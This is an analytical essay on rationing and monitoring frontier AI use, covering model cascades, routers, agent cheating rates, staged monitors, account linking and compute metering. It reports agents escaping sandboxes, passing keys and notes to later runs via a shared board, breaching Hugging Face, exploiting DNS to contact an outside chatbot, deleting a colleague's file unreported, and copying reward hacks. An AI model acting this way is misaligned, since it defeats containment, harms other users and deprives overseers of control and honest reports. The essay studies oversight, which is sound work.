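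OpenAI has since put high-risk runs in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. But the July agents were already supposed to be isolated, and they also exchanged files through outside services. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the test environment, because agents will be much more capable in six months. Cotra also wants developers to remove the motive to cheat.

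OpenAI had in effect tried clearing the shared storage on July 6, when rebuilding the software store after an outage erased the existing messages. Agents posted on a new board on July 8, about 19 hours after the earliest run in the investigators' records. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the attack had been in training while an earlier board existed. Deleting the messages could not remove what the model had learned from using a board.

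Clearing the storage again after July 13 would probably have kept the agents of July 19 from finding their predecessors' keys. Clearing it every night during the attack would have achieved less, because many agents ran for days and could have posted their notes again. It would have worked better if OpenAI had ended every run at the same time, cleared the storage, and only then started the next batch. A per-run cap could be part of that routine if the runs also started together. Even then, OpenAI would have had to find the files and programs that agents had left on other companies' computers.

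A company could also set one limit on the combined use of all runs that share work. The 1,200 agents would then have reached their limit much sooner. But OpenAI would have needed to know which runs were connected, and the leaders responsible for its incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

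## Model cascades and how they change the risk

A company can run its strongest model less often without setting a fixed limit, by giving most of the work to a cheaper one. In a model cascade, a weak model tries each task first, and the strong model takes over only if the weak one seems unable to do it. A router instead picks a model for each task before any model answers. Companies use both mainly to save money. Either can also limit use of the strong model, but it does so on tasks that look easy, which may not be the ones where that model is dangerous.

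### How a cascade works

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a broken kettle is still under guarantee. The weak model writes an answer, and a scorer estimates how likely that answer is to be right. The software compares this confidence score with a threshold, such as 0.8. If the score is 0.9, the customer gets the weak model's answer. If it is 0.6, the software sends the question to the strong model, and the customer sees only that model's answer.

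The scorer can be a small separate model trained on graded answers. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes cascades that instead ask the weak model to check its own answer, or ask it the same question several times and switch to the stronger model if the answers differ. Agents sometimes fail in more obvious ways. In *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), a stronger model took over a step when the weak one kept replying in the wrong format or repeating the same action.

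A router uses only the request, so it usually has less information than a scorer that evaluates an attempt. But routing avoids spending compute on weak attempts that the system then discards.

If a weak attempt costs c, a strong attempt costs C, and the cascade escalates a share e of tasks, the average cost per task is:

c + e × C

If the weak model costs 1 per task, the strong model costs 20, and a tenth of tasks are escalated, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 per task, excluding the scorer. Using the strong model every time would cost 20. A router that split the tasks the same way would cost 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. The cascade saves money over always using the strong model as long as it escalates fewer than 95 percent of tasks.

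The strong model's runs fall by 90 percent if the company doesn't take on more work. But the money that used to pay for 3,000 tasks now pays for 20,000, and the cascade would escalate 2,000 of those to the strong model. If the company spent all its savings on more tasks, the strong model's runs would fall by only a third. A company that wants a cascade to limit the strong model's use therefore also needs a cap on that model's total use.

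### What cascades save in practice

Chen, Zaharia and Zou built an early cascade for commercial language models in *FrugalGPT* (2023). They trained a small model to score the answers, and their software chose the order of the models and the score threshold at each stage. At best, the cascade matched the strongest single model at 98 percent lower cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes a smaller saving from the same work, in which the cascade matched GPT-4 on one test at a fifth of the cost.

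RouteLLM, a router that Ong and colleagues published in 2024, learned from people's preferences between different models' answers. On a test of conversation, it kept about 95 percent of GPT-4's score and cut costs by about 73 percent. On two other tests, it cut costs by only about 33 and 29 percent.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router learned from measured correctness, which answers users preferred and when they switched models. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models took over, so the system in effect rationed the stronger models and used weaker ones as a fallback. After the launch,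 Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance and that many people blamed the router.

Researchers have since built larger tests of routing. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models, including GPT-5 and 12 other leading models with very different prices. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) used this benchmark among others and found that many routers halved the cost if users accepted 90 to 92.5 percent of the best single model's quality. When the routers had to match that model's full quality, several saved almost nothing, and the paper's own method cost 94 percent as much as using the best model alone. If the strong model cost 20 times as much per task as the weak one, a router with that 6 percent saving would send about 93 percent of tasks to the strong model.

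A perfect router would save far more. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that choosing the right model for every question would match the top model's quality at 85 percent lower cost. It used different tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that weak models can do much of the work and that the hard part is knowing which tasks to give them.

### Failures that stay with the weak model

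A threshold tuned for cost treats all mistakes alike. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, imagine an assistant that receives three requests: to rewrite a meeting note, to look up a supplier's current returns policy, and to change a customer's account. A bad rewrite wastes a few minutes, while an unauthorized change to an account could do real damage. If the account change looks easy, a cascade tuned for cost will leave it with the weak model.

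Suppose the weak model gets 1,000 of 10,000 tasks wrong. The scorer catches 800 of these mistakes and also escalates 200 correct answers. It judges 96 percent of the answers correctly, and the cascade costs 3 per task. But 200 wrong answers go out with high confidence scores. If ten of the 10,000 tasks could cause serious harm, all ten could be among those 200 without changing the scorer's accuracy. Abbas and colleagues warn that a router can predict average quality well and still send the worst cases to the weak model.

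Nothing prompts anyone to look at these failures, but the company can find some of them by having people grade a random sample of the answers that the cascade did not escalate. In the example, a sample of 500 would include about 11 wrong answers, though probably none from the ten dangerous tasks.

A router could try to predict harm directly. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested this using 44 models' answers to 393 requests designed to draw out harmful content. It measured how often the router's predictions ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.856 for requests from the same categories as the training data and 0.651 for requests from new categories, which are the ones a safety router most needs to handle. On the new categories, the tuned router almost always sent every request to a single model.

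Bhatti and Vaddina also tested 96 cascades. Only 13 reduced harm for the same planned budget without becoming less useful, and in 12 of those the gain came from the cheap model, not from escalation. A company might therefore do as well by using one good cheap model for everything.

Routers face a further problem with agents because they choose a model before the agent reads files or web pages that may contain hidden instructions. On one set of agent tests, Bhatti and Vaddina found that even a perfect choice in advance would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because one model already caused almost no harm. Adding a defense made a much larger difference. For GPT-4o, the strongest defense cut harm from 48 percent to 7 percent.

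Users can also shape their requests so that a router sends them to a stronger or less guarded model, as *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes.

### Whether the weaker model is safer

Using a cascade for safety assumes that the weak model is the safer one. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published evidence on one kind of misbehavior, cheating on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

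Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. If a router sent nine tenths of the scenarios to Flash at random and the rest to Neon, the cheating rate would be 0.9 × 62.8 + 0.1 × 8.0, or about 57 percent. The same calculation gives very different results for other companies' models:

| Weak model | Strong model | Weak model's cheating rate | Strong model's cheating rate | Rate with nine tenths sent to the weak model |
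|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Neon | 62.8% | 8.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Each of these weak models cheated at least as often as its stronger partner, but only Flash cheated much more. The estimates are rough, and the 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The Google models also belong to different generations, which may explain much of the gap between them. Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, over three times as often as its successor. Flash's result is therefore a reason for a company to test the particular weak model it plans to use, but it is poor evidence about weak models in general.

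How the models rank also depends on which danger is considered. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. In Gray Swan's November contest for attackers, GPT-6.1 Terra, from one of OpenAI's cheaper lines, was the hardest of 24 models to break.

A cascade could do worse than the random router in the calculation. Cheating often means passing an automatic check without doing the work, so a scorer that relies on such checks will give a successful cheat a high score. The cascade would then escalate mostly honest failures. If Flash had cheated in none of the tenth of scenarios that went to Neon, the overall cheating rate would be 63.6 percent, with 62.8 points from Flash and 0.8 from Neon.

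If the scorer instead recognized every cheat and escalated only those scenarios, Neon would handle 62.8 percent of all scenarios. Assuming Neon cheated in 8 percent of those, the overall cheating rate would be 5 percent, lower than Neon's own. With the earlier prices, the average cost would be 13.6 instead of 20. But the weak model would have to work in a sandbox until the scorer had checked its attempt, because escalating to Neon wouldn't restore a file the weak model had deleted.

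The handover can also spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The agents were teammates sharing a record, not models in a cascade, but a strong model that receives a weak model's failed attempt is in a similar position. Giving the strong model only the original task would be safer, though it would then have to repeat any useful work the weak model had done.

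### Cheating and severe harm

Flash cheats nearly eight times as often as Neon, so if Neon's cheats did eight times as much damage on average, the two would cause about the same expected harm. A difference that large is plausible. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly. An AI model rated 79 percent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and users probably report dramatic incidents more often than minor ones. Still, a few severe incidents could easily do more damage than all the minor ones combined.

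The Decoder reports UK AISI's warning that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but it also broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network. Most cheap models presumably couldn't carry out that kind of attack, however often they cheat.

A model that rarely cheats in ordinary work may also behave differently in a hacking test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of Astra took unauthorized attack actions more often than two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the classifiers meant to block such actions, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what it could do in normal use.

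Cheating rates depend on the instructions as well as the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and found that stricter instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. A company could try better instructions for its weak model before paying for more runs of the strong one.

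Cheating on small tasks may still predict trouble where the stakes are higher, a view quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This is a good reason not to trust Flash with a customer's account, but it doesn't show that Neon would be eight times safer there.

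### Weaker models in safety research

Rationing strong models would hinder safety research less if researchers could do much of their work on weaker ones. *AIs at the current capability level may be important* gives two reasons to expect that they could.

The first is trust, because some experiments need a model that people are confident isn't secretly working against them, and the strongest models may not qualify. For example, researchers can train a copy of a model to misbehave and test whether their methods distinguish it from the original. If the original was already misbehaving, the comparison is worthless, so a weaker model that researchers understand well is a safer starting point. Researchers can also measure how an ability grows across trusted models, then check whether a stronger model falls well short of the trend, which might mean it is hiding what it can do.

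The other reason is computation. Suppose an experiment needs a million passes through a strong model, and an AI researcher based on the same model uses 1,000 passes to set it up. The AI researcher could instead use 10,000 passes to redesign the experiment for a model that needs one-hundredth of the computation per pass. Running the experiment would then take the equivalent of 10,000 strong-model passes, and the total would fall from 1,001,000 to 20,000. If the smaller experiment were equally informative, researchers could run 50 of them with the computation needed for the original.

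Research on a weaker model often won't be as informative as research on the strong one. The article accepts as "mostly right" the opposing argument that today's models differ too much from the dangerous ones to come. Even neighboring versions can differ. A researcher who worked only with Fable 5.1 would have missed how much less Fable 5.2 cheated in peralice's experiment when told that the task was part of a benchmark. Researchers can develop and compare methods on weaker models, but they still need some runs of the strong model to check that the methods work on it.

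A cheap model isn't necessarily a trusted one. Flash, for example, cheats in most runs, so it would be a poor choice for an experiment that needs an honest baseline.

### A cascade built for safety

A company that builds a cascade for safety has to decide where dangerous tasks should go. If it fears that the weak model will make a mistake, as with the customer's account, it should send such tasks to the strong model or to a person. If it fears what the strong model can do, it should keep them away from that model, as Anthropic does when Fable's classifiers pass questions about biology to a weaker Claude. A cascade tuned for cost could instead send a difficult question about a dangerous virus to the strong model. The system therefore needs to score possible damage as well as the chance of error.

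Abbas and colleagues propose setting a fixed budget for severe harm that savings cannot offset. The company first decides how often it will tolerate each kind of severe failure. It then rules out every threshold that would exceed this budget and picks the most valuable of the rest.

The table shows invented results for 100,000 tasks, with the same prices as before. It assumes that the strong model causes a severe failure once in 10,000 tasks, whichever tasks it gets.

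| Share of tasks escalated | Average cost | Severe failures by the weak model | Severe failures by the strong model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 30% | 7 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 60% | 13 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| All, with no weak attempt | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the company cared only about cost, it would escalate 10 percent of tasks and have about twice as many severe failures as with no cascade. If it allowed at most 12 severe failures, it would escalate 30 percent at a cost of 7. If it allowed at most 5, no threshold would meet that limit, and the company would have to refuse some tasks or send them to people.

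Real failure rates would be hard to establish. By the rule of three, the company would need 25,000 graded tasks without a severe failure to show that the rate was below 12 in 100,000. Abbas and colleagues add that the budget should hold for each group of people that failures could affect, because a low average can hide a high rate for one group. They also say the company shouldn't set the budget alone, since it profits from a loose one. They have not tested their framework in an experiment.

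For agents, the cascade should also be able to escalate during a run. A request to tidy a folder looks harmless until the agent is about to delete something, so the software could check each irreversible action just before it happens.

A company could test such a cascade by running the same tasks in a sandbox under five arrangements: the weak model alone, the strong model alone, a cascade tuned for cost, a cascade tuned for safety, and a cascade that escalates the same share of tasks as the safety cascade but picks them at random. The tasks should come from real use, with extra dangerous ones added and the results weighted to match how common dangerous tasks are in real use. The test should include some kinds of task that were missing from the data the company used to set the thresholds, because Bhatti and Vaddina's router failed on such tasks. The people grading the damage shouldn't know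 which arrangement produced it.

Reliably detecting a fall in severe failures from 21 to 11 per 100,000 would take about 250,000 tasks under each arrangement. Counting near misses instead could cut that to about 2,500, if they were 100 times as common and fell in the same proportion. The company could also test whether bad behavior carries over from the weak model to the strong one by giving the strong model the weak one's attempt in half of the escalated tasks and only the original request in the other half.

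If the safety cascade did no better than random escalation, its scores would add nothing, and the company could get the same protection by giving more tasks to whichever model had proved safer.

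## Whether use can be metered and its patterns read

A ration stops harmless runs along with harmful ones, because nobody knows in advance which are which. Some people would rather leave use unlimited, monitor it closely and stop only the runs that look dangerous. In their view, a company that can recognize a harmful run has no reason to block thousands of harmless ones.

Monitoring has to work very well to prevent as much harm as a strict ration on runs. If every run is equally dangerous, cutting runs tenfold removes 90 percent of the expected harm. If a monitor instead covers 85 percent of runs and flags 90 percent of the harmful ones among them, and staff stop 80 percent of those in time, monitoring prevents 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 61 percent, of the harm. A ration that cut runs by a factor of 2.6 would prevent the same amount, but honest users would lose more than half their work.

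Usage caps and monitoring both need a reliable record of who runs what. A cap fails if one person can pose as a hundred users, and a monitor can miss a pattern spread across accounts it can't link.

### Signals and stages

Usage-based monitoring checks patterns of use, as well as single requests, for signs of danger. The simplest signal is volume, such as an account that suddenly sends 100 times its usual number of requests. Timing can also help, because requests that arrive every four seconds all night probably come from a program. Near-identical requests may mean that someone is trying different wordings to get around a block on a topic. Several accounts may belong to one user if they share a payment card or a network address, or if they start and stop together.

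All these signals have innocent explanations. A company that sorts its e-mail with a model sends thousands of similar requests around the clock, and a whole university may share a few network addresses. Some dangerous use also follows ordinary patterns. Software that only counted requests might not have distinguished the 31 minutes in which Mythos wrote its Windows exploit from any other programming session, so an AI company has to check content too.

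Thorough checks are expensive, so companies run a cheap check on every session and a thorough one only on the sessions the cheap check flags, as in a model cascade. If the cheap check costs 1 unit per session, the thorough one costs 200, and the cheap check flags one session in 1,000, the average cost is 1.2 units per session, compared with 200 if every session got the thorough check.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. A second model then reviews suspicious work, and the later layers investigate further before people respond.

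The second check, which uses more compute, sees only the sessions that the lighter first check flags, so it can't catch what the first one missed. If the first check flags 99 percent of harmful sessions and the second confirms 90 percent of those, together they catch 89 percent. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research group GovAI, criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks without reporting how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after the later filters.

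### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and a monitor flags 99 percent of harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It flags 9.9 harmful sessions on average, and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

About 1 flag in 100 is real. At six minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 100 hours to find ten harmful sessions.

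A second check greatly increases the share of flags that are real. If it keeps 95 percent of the real flags and clears 98 percent of the false ones, 9.4 real flags and 20 false ones remain, so nearly a third are real. That assumes the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If the same harmless security lesson triggers both, the second will clear far fewer false alarms.

Rationing changes these numbers in a way that depends on which sessions it removes:

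| What the ration removes | Sessions left | Harmful sessions left | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 90% of sessions, at random | 100,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 90% of sessions, all harmless | 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% of sessions, including nine of the ten harmful ones | 990,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 990 | 0.1% |

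Cutting the number of sessions tenfold at random leaves the share of flags that are real unchanged, but the same reviewers can spend ten times as long on each flag. They could also make the monitor more sensitive, because flagging 1 percent of harmless sessions would still raise only 1,000 false alarms.

The share of flags that turn out to be real is highest in the third row, where only honest users cut back and the ration prevented no harm. The last row could come from a cap that affects only extremely heavy users, such as people running posting campaigns. Nearly every flag would be false there, even though the cap had prevented 90 percent of the harm. A company therefore shouldn't judge a ration by the share of its monitor's flags that are real.

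The 99 percent detection rate would also be hard to confirm. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 known harmful sessions, all detected, to show that its monitor misses no more than 1 percent. If 10 sessions per million are harmful, it would take 30 million sessions to get 300 harmful ones, and people would have to find them without relying on the monitor. In practice, companies have to use simulated attacks, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

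### What OpenAI watches

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. It also monitors everything its strongest models do during research.

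*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives more precise figures than "most." The two reviewers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI from July 21, where they had access to its code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated that 75 to 94 percent of the work done by agents based on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

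The figure for employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was 99.2 percent. But a technical gap left about 10 percent of that eligible work unmonitored from May to July, so the monitor covered about 89 percent. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap, and they closed it during the review.

Monitoring can cover most use of AI models and still miss important activity. Before the July attack, OpenAI was already monitoring a large majority of its employees' use of programming agents, but not the hacking tests in which the attack began. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, it requires monitoring of all use with tools.

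The strongest evidence for monitoring AI models rather than cutting how much they run is OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A warning that early could have allowed staff to prevent the breach while leaving most of the tests running. But OpenAI made this estimate after the attack, when its investigators had already made the monitor better at recognizing the kinds of behavior involved, and the next attack may look different.

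Staff also have to act on a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert.

A case in September is a better test, because the monitor worked without hindsight. An agent in training on a task that involved searching for information exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

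Most of that delay came after a person had started looking. A one-hour cap on each run would have ended this agent's run sooner than the staff did, though other agents could still have found the same fault. The cap would have complemented the monitor, which identified the fault, by limiting how long one agent could exploit it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every job in which the company runs a model for research, and that can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Because the system works where the models run, researchers don't have to build a stop button into their own programs. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. A company with such a system already has much of what it would need to ration its own research, because it can track and interrupt every job.

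One detected escape is little evidence of how many others went unnoticed. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March OpenAI couldn't yet measure how many cases its monitor for programming agents missed in real use. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees flagged independently, but this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases, according to the GovAI paper.

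### One user with thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that outsiders had used thousands of false accounts to copy its models through distillation, which means training another model to imitate a strong model's answers. Distillation needs a great deal of the strong model's output, so it seems like the kind of misuse that a cap should stop.

A cap on each account hardly slows someone who copies a model through many accounts. Suppose the copier wants 10 billion tokens of output. At 100,000 tokens a minute, Anthropic's limit for Fable in its lowest standard tier, one account would need about 70 days, while 5,000 accounts would need 20 minutes. If the copier took a week instead, each of the 5,000 accounts would average about 200 tokens a minute, or 0.2 percent of its limit. A cap strict enough to interfere with the copying would cut off almost every ordinary customer first.

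Monitoring has an advantage here because every extra account gives the company another chance to notice something. If each of 5,000 accounts independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being detected, the exposure formula gives a 99.3 percent chance that at least one is. Finding one account helps only if the company can trace it to the others, for example through a shared payment method. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's investigators, both AI agents and people, look for copying and for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a check on one conversation can't do.

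Once a company has linked the accounts, it can apply one cap to the whole group. If it mistakenly linked all the accounts at a university with one network address, 10,000 students might have to share one person's allowance. Requiring identity documents would make false accounts harder to open, but it would also end anonymous use. A user can still divide work among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which can see the user's total use. Capping that total would require a shared register of customers.

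### Counting computation from outside

Governments could meter computers instead of tracking users. Chips and electricity are much easier to count than people, but counting them leaves out most of the information needed to ration use. A data center with 10,000 H100 chips working at a fifth of their full speed produces about 10 million tokens a second if it runs a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If the model uses a trillion parameters per token, it produces 1 million. The electricity bill could be the same in both cases, and governments couldn't tell from it whether the tokens came from a thousand long runs or a million short ones.

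*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes MIRI's proposal to ban large training runs while letting people continue to use existing models. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether each group of chips was training a new model or running an existing one.

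At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. The researchers want governments to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow fewer inspections. Distinguishing training a model from running one would be enough to enforce MIRI's ban. Rationing would need a meter that could also identify the model and count its tokens.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes audits of how AI companies divide their computation. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent to run models for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. The share for published safety research could start at 5 percent and rise if the research proved useful. Companies would have little reason to disguise ordinary research as safety research, because their competitors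 could read the results.

This is almost the reverse of rationing customers, because it sets a minimum for their use so that less computation is left for the company's own research. It would not limit misuse by customers or accidents in their work, but it would limit how much a company could use its strongest models to build stronger ones.

Auditors would need nearly as much access as a senior employee. They would have to check that work recorded as customer use really was for customers, and that it didn't help the company indirectly. A company could sell computation to a partner that used it to generate training data, then buy the data. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors.

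The group also suggests a rule that would ration the newest models directly, by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Enforcing this would take more than a count of tokens, because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research.

### Laws that stop counting after training

The best-known legal thresholds measure only the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on those above 10²⁶. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, such thresholds are appealing because developers can estimate training computation in advance, regulators can verify it afterwards, and the thresholds spare small companies and universities.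 The article recommends using them as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

Running a model can eventually take far more computation than training it. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that uses 200 billion FLOP per token matches its training computation after 500 trillion tokens. A company producing 10 trillion tokens a day would produce that many in 50 days. The EU counts the computation used to run models towards its threshold when they are generating training data, but not when customers are using them.

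Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that these laws miss models that become much more capable when they think for longer. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Ord raised a similar concern, and Aguirre's proposed limits would count the computation used to run a model as well as to train it. Caparelli Piochi proposes a more modest remedy, in which companies would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, support that declaration with logs that auditors could inspect, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget.

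The declaration would make safety tests more realistic, but it wouldn't measure use. Caparelli Piochi notes that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls. With a declared maximum of 100,000 tokens a call, 300 calls could use 30 million tokens without breaking any limit. A law meant to ration use would have to link the runs that belong to the same task and count their total use.

### Models on private hardware

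Nobody can meter a model in this way once its owner has published the weights, because anyone with suitable chips can download the model and run it without an account, a rate limit or a monitor. Caparelli Piochi accepts that budget declarations work only where the provider controls the computers. For open-weight models, the proposal relies on information published with the model. This information can describe what the model does with a large budget, but it can't identify who runs the model with one.

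A hardware limit designed to prevent the training of powerful new models is far too loose to ration the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At a fifth of full speed, 16 such chips could produce about 16,000 tokens a second from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. That is 1.4 billion tokens a day, enough for almost 140 runs of 10 million tokens each.

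Cloud companies keep billing records for the chips they rent out, so governments could ask them to report large customers. Private owners of chips would be much harder to track, and a rule strict enough to cover them would also apply to many small businesses and laboratories.

How much this weakens rationing depends on how far open-weight models trail the strongest ones. In August, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had used against Hugging Face. If that takes a year, rationing the strongest models would delay attackers by at most a year, as would monitoring their accounts. Both would still reduce accidents inside the companies, because the companies' strongest models would remain on computers they control.

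### Privacy and control of the meter

A cap needs less private information than a monitor does. To enforce a monthly allowance, a company has to know how many tokens each customer used, but not whether they asked about a divorce or a disease. A monitor that checks content has to process those conversations. In the base-rate example, it would also send about 1,000 harmless sessions in every million for a closer check, or about 100,000 a day if there were 100 million sessions daily.

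Staged checks reduce how much human reviewers read, because software can clear most false alarms. Companies can also delete records quickly and hide names from reviewers. But deleting records makes it harder to see patterns that develop slowly, and linking accounts requires the information that hiding names is meant to protect. The cap also loses much of its privacy advantage if the company has to verify everyone's identity to enforce it.

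Whoever controls the meter also gains power over other people's work. A government that knew each organization's use could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, and an AI company could learn which of its customers were building competing products. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by a council that the United States and China would initially run. They admit that the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian abuse and could leak sensitive information, but they think the present course is more dangerous.

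Simple rules are harder to abuse. AI Futures Project argues that a government couldn't easily use a computation limit to punish one company, because the limit would apply to all of them equally. Its most ambitious proposal, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, would leave more room for bias. Similarly, a published allowance that everyone gets is harder to abuse than monitoring in which the operator decides whose behavior looks suspicious. This is a serious argument for rationing, as long as the operator can't quietly grant exceptions.

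### What an outsider could verify today

The public can confirm very little about how companies run their models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public learned of the July attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No policy then in force for managing the risks of the strongest models required them to tell the public or even a government.

| A company's claim | What an outsider can check now | What would settle it |
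|---|---|---|
| Customers can't exceed a certain rate | Open an account and try | A list of private exceptions |
| Staff monitor most use | Company statements and, for OpenAI, one outside estimate from last summer | Regular figures for each kind of use |
| The monitor would catch an attack | Results that the company publishes | The share of simulated attacks that reach a person |
| The strong model ran a certain number of times | Figures that the company publishes | An auditor's count from the company's records |

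The GovAI paper asks companies for the figures in the second and third rows. As far as its researchers knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents. Rein and Kaufman's estimate also suggests that coverage is hard to measure, since even people with access to OpenAI's code could only narrow it to between 75 and 94 percent for agents running the company's strongest models.

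OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, says that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They will work under agreed rules on publication and conflicts of interest, but OpenAI has invited them voluntarily.

Such assessors could check coverage without reading every conversation. They could pick 300 runs at random from the company's list of jobs and look for a monitoring record for each. If they found all 300, they could be 95 percent confident that the monitor covered at least 99 percent of the runs on the list. To check that the list was complete, they would also have to compare the computation it accounts for with the hours the company's chips had run. They could use the same comparison to check whether the company was keeping to a ration.
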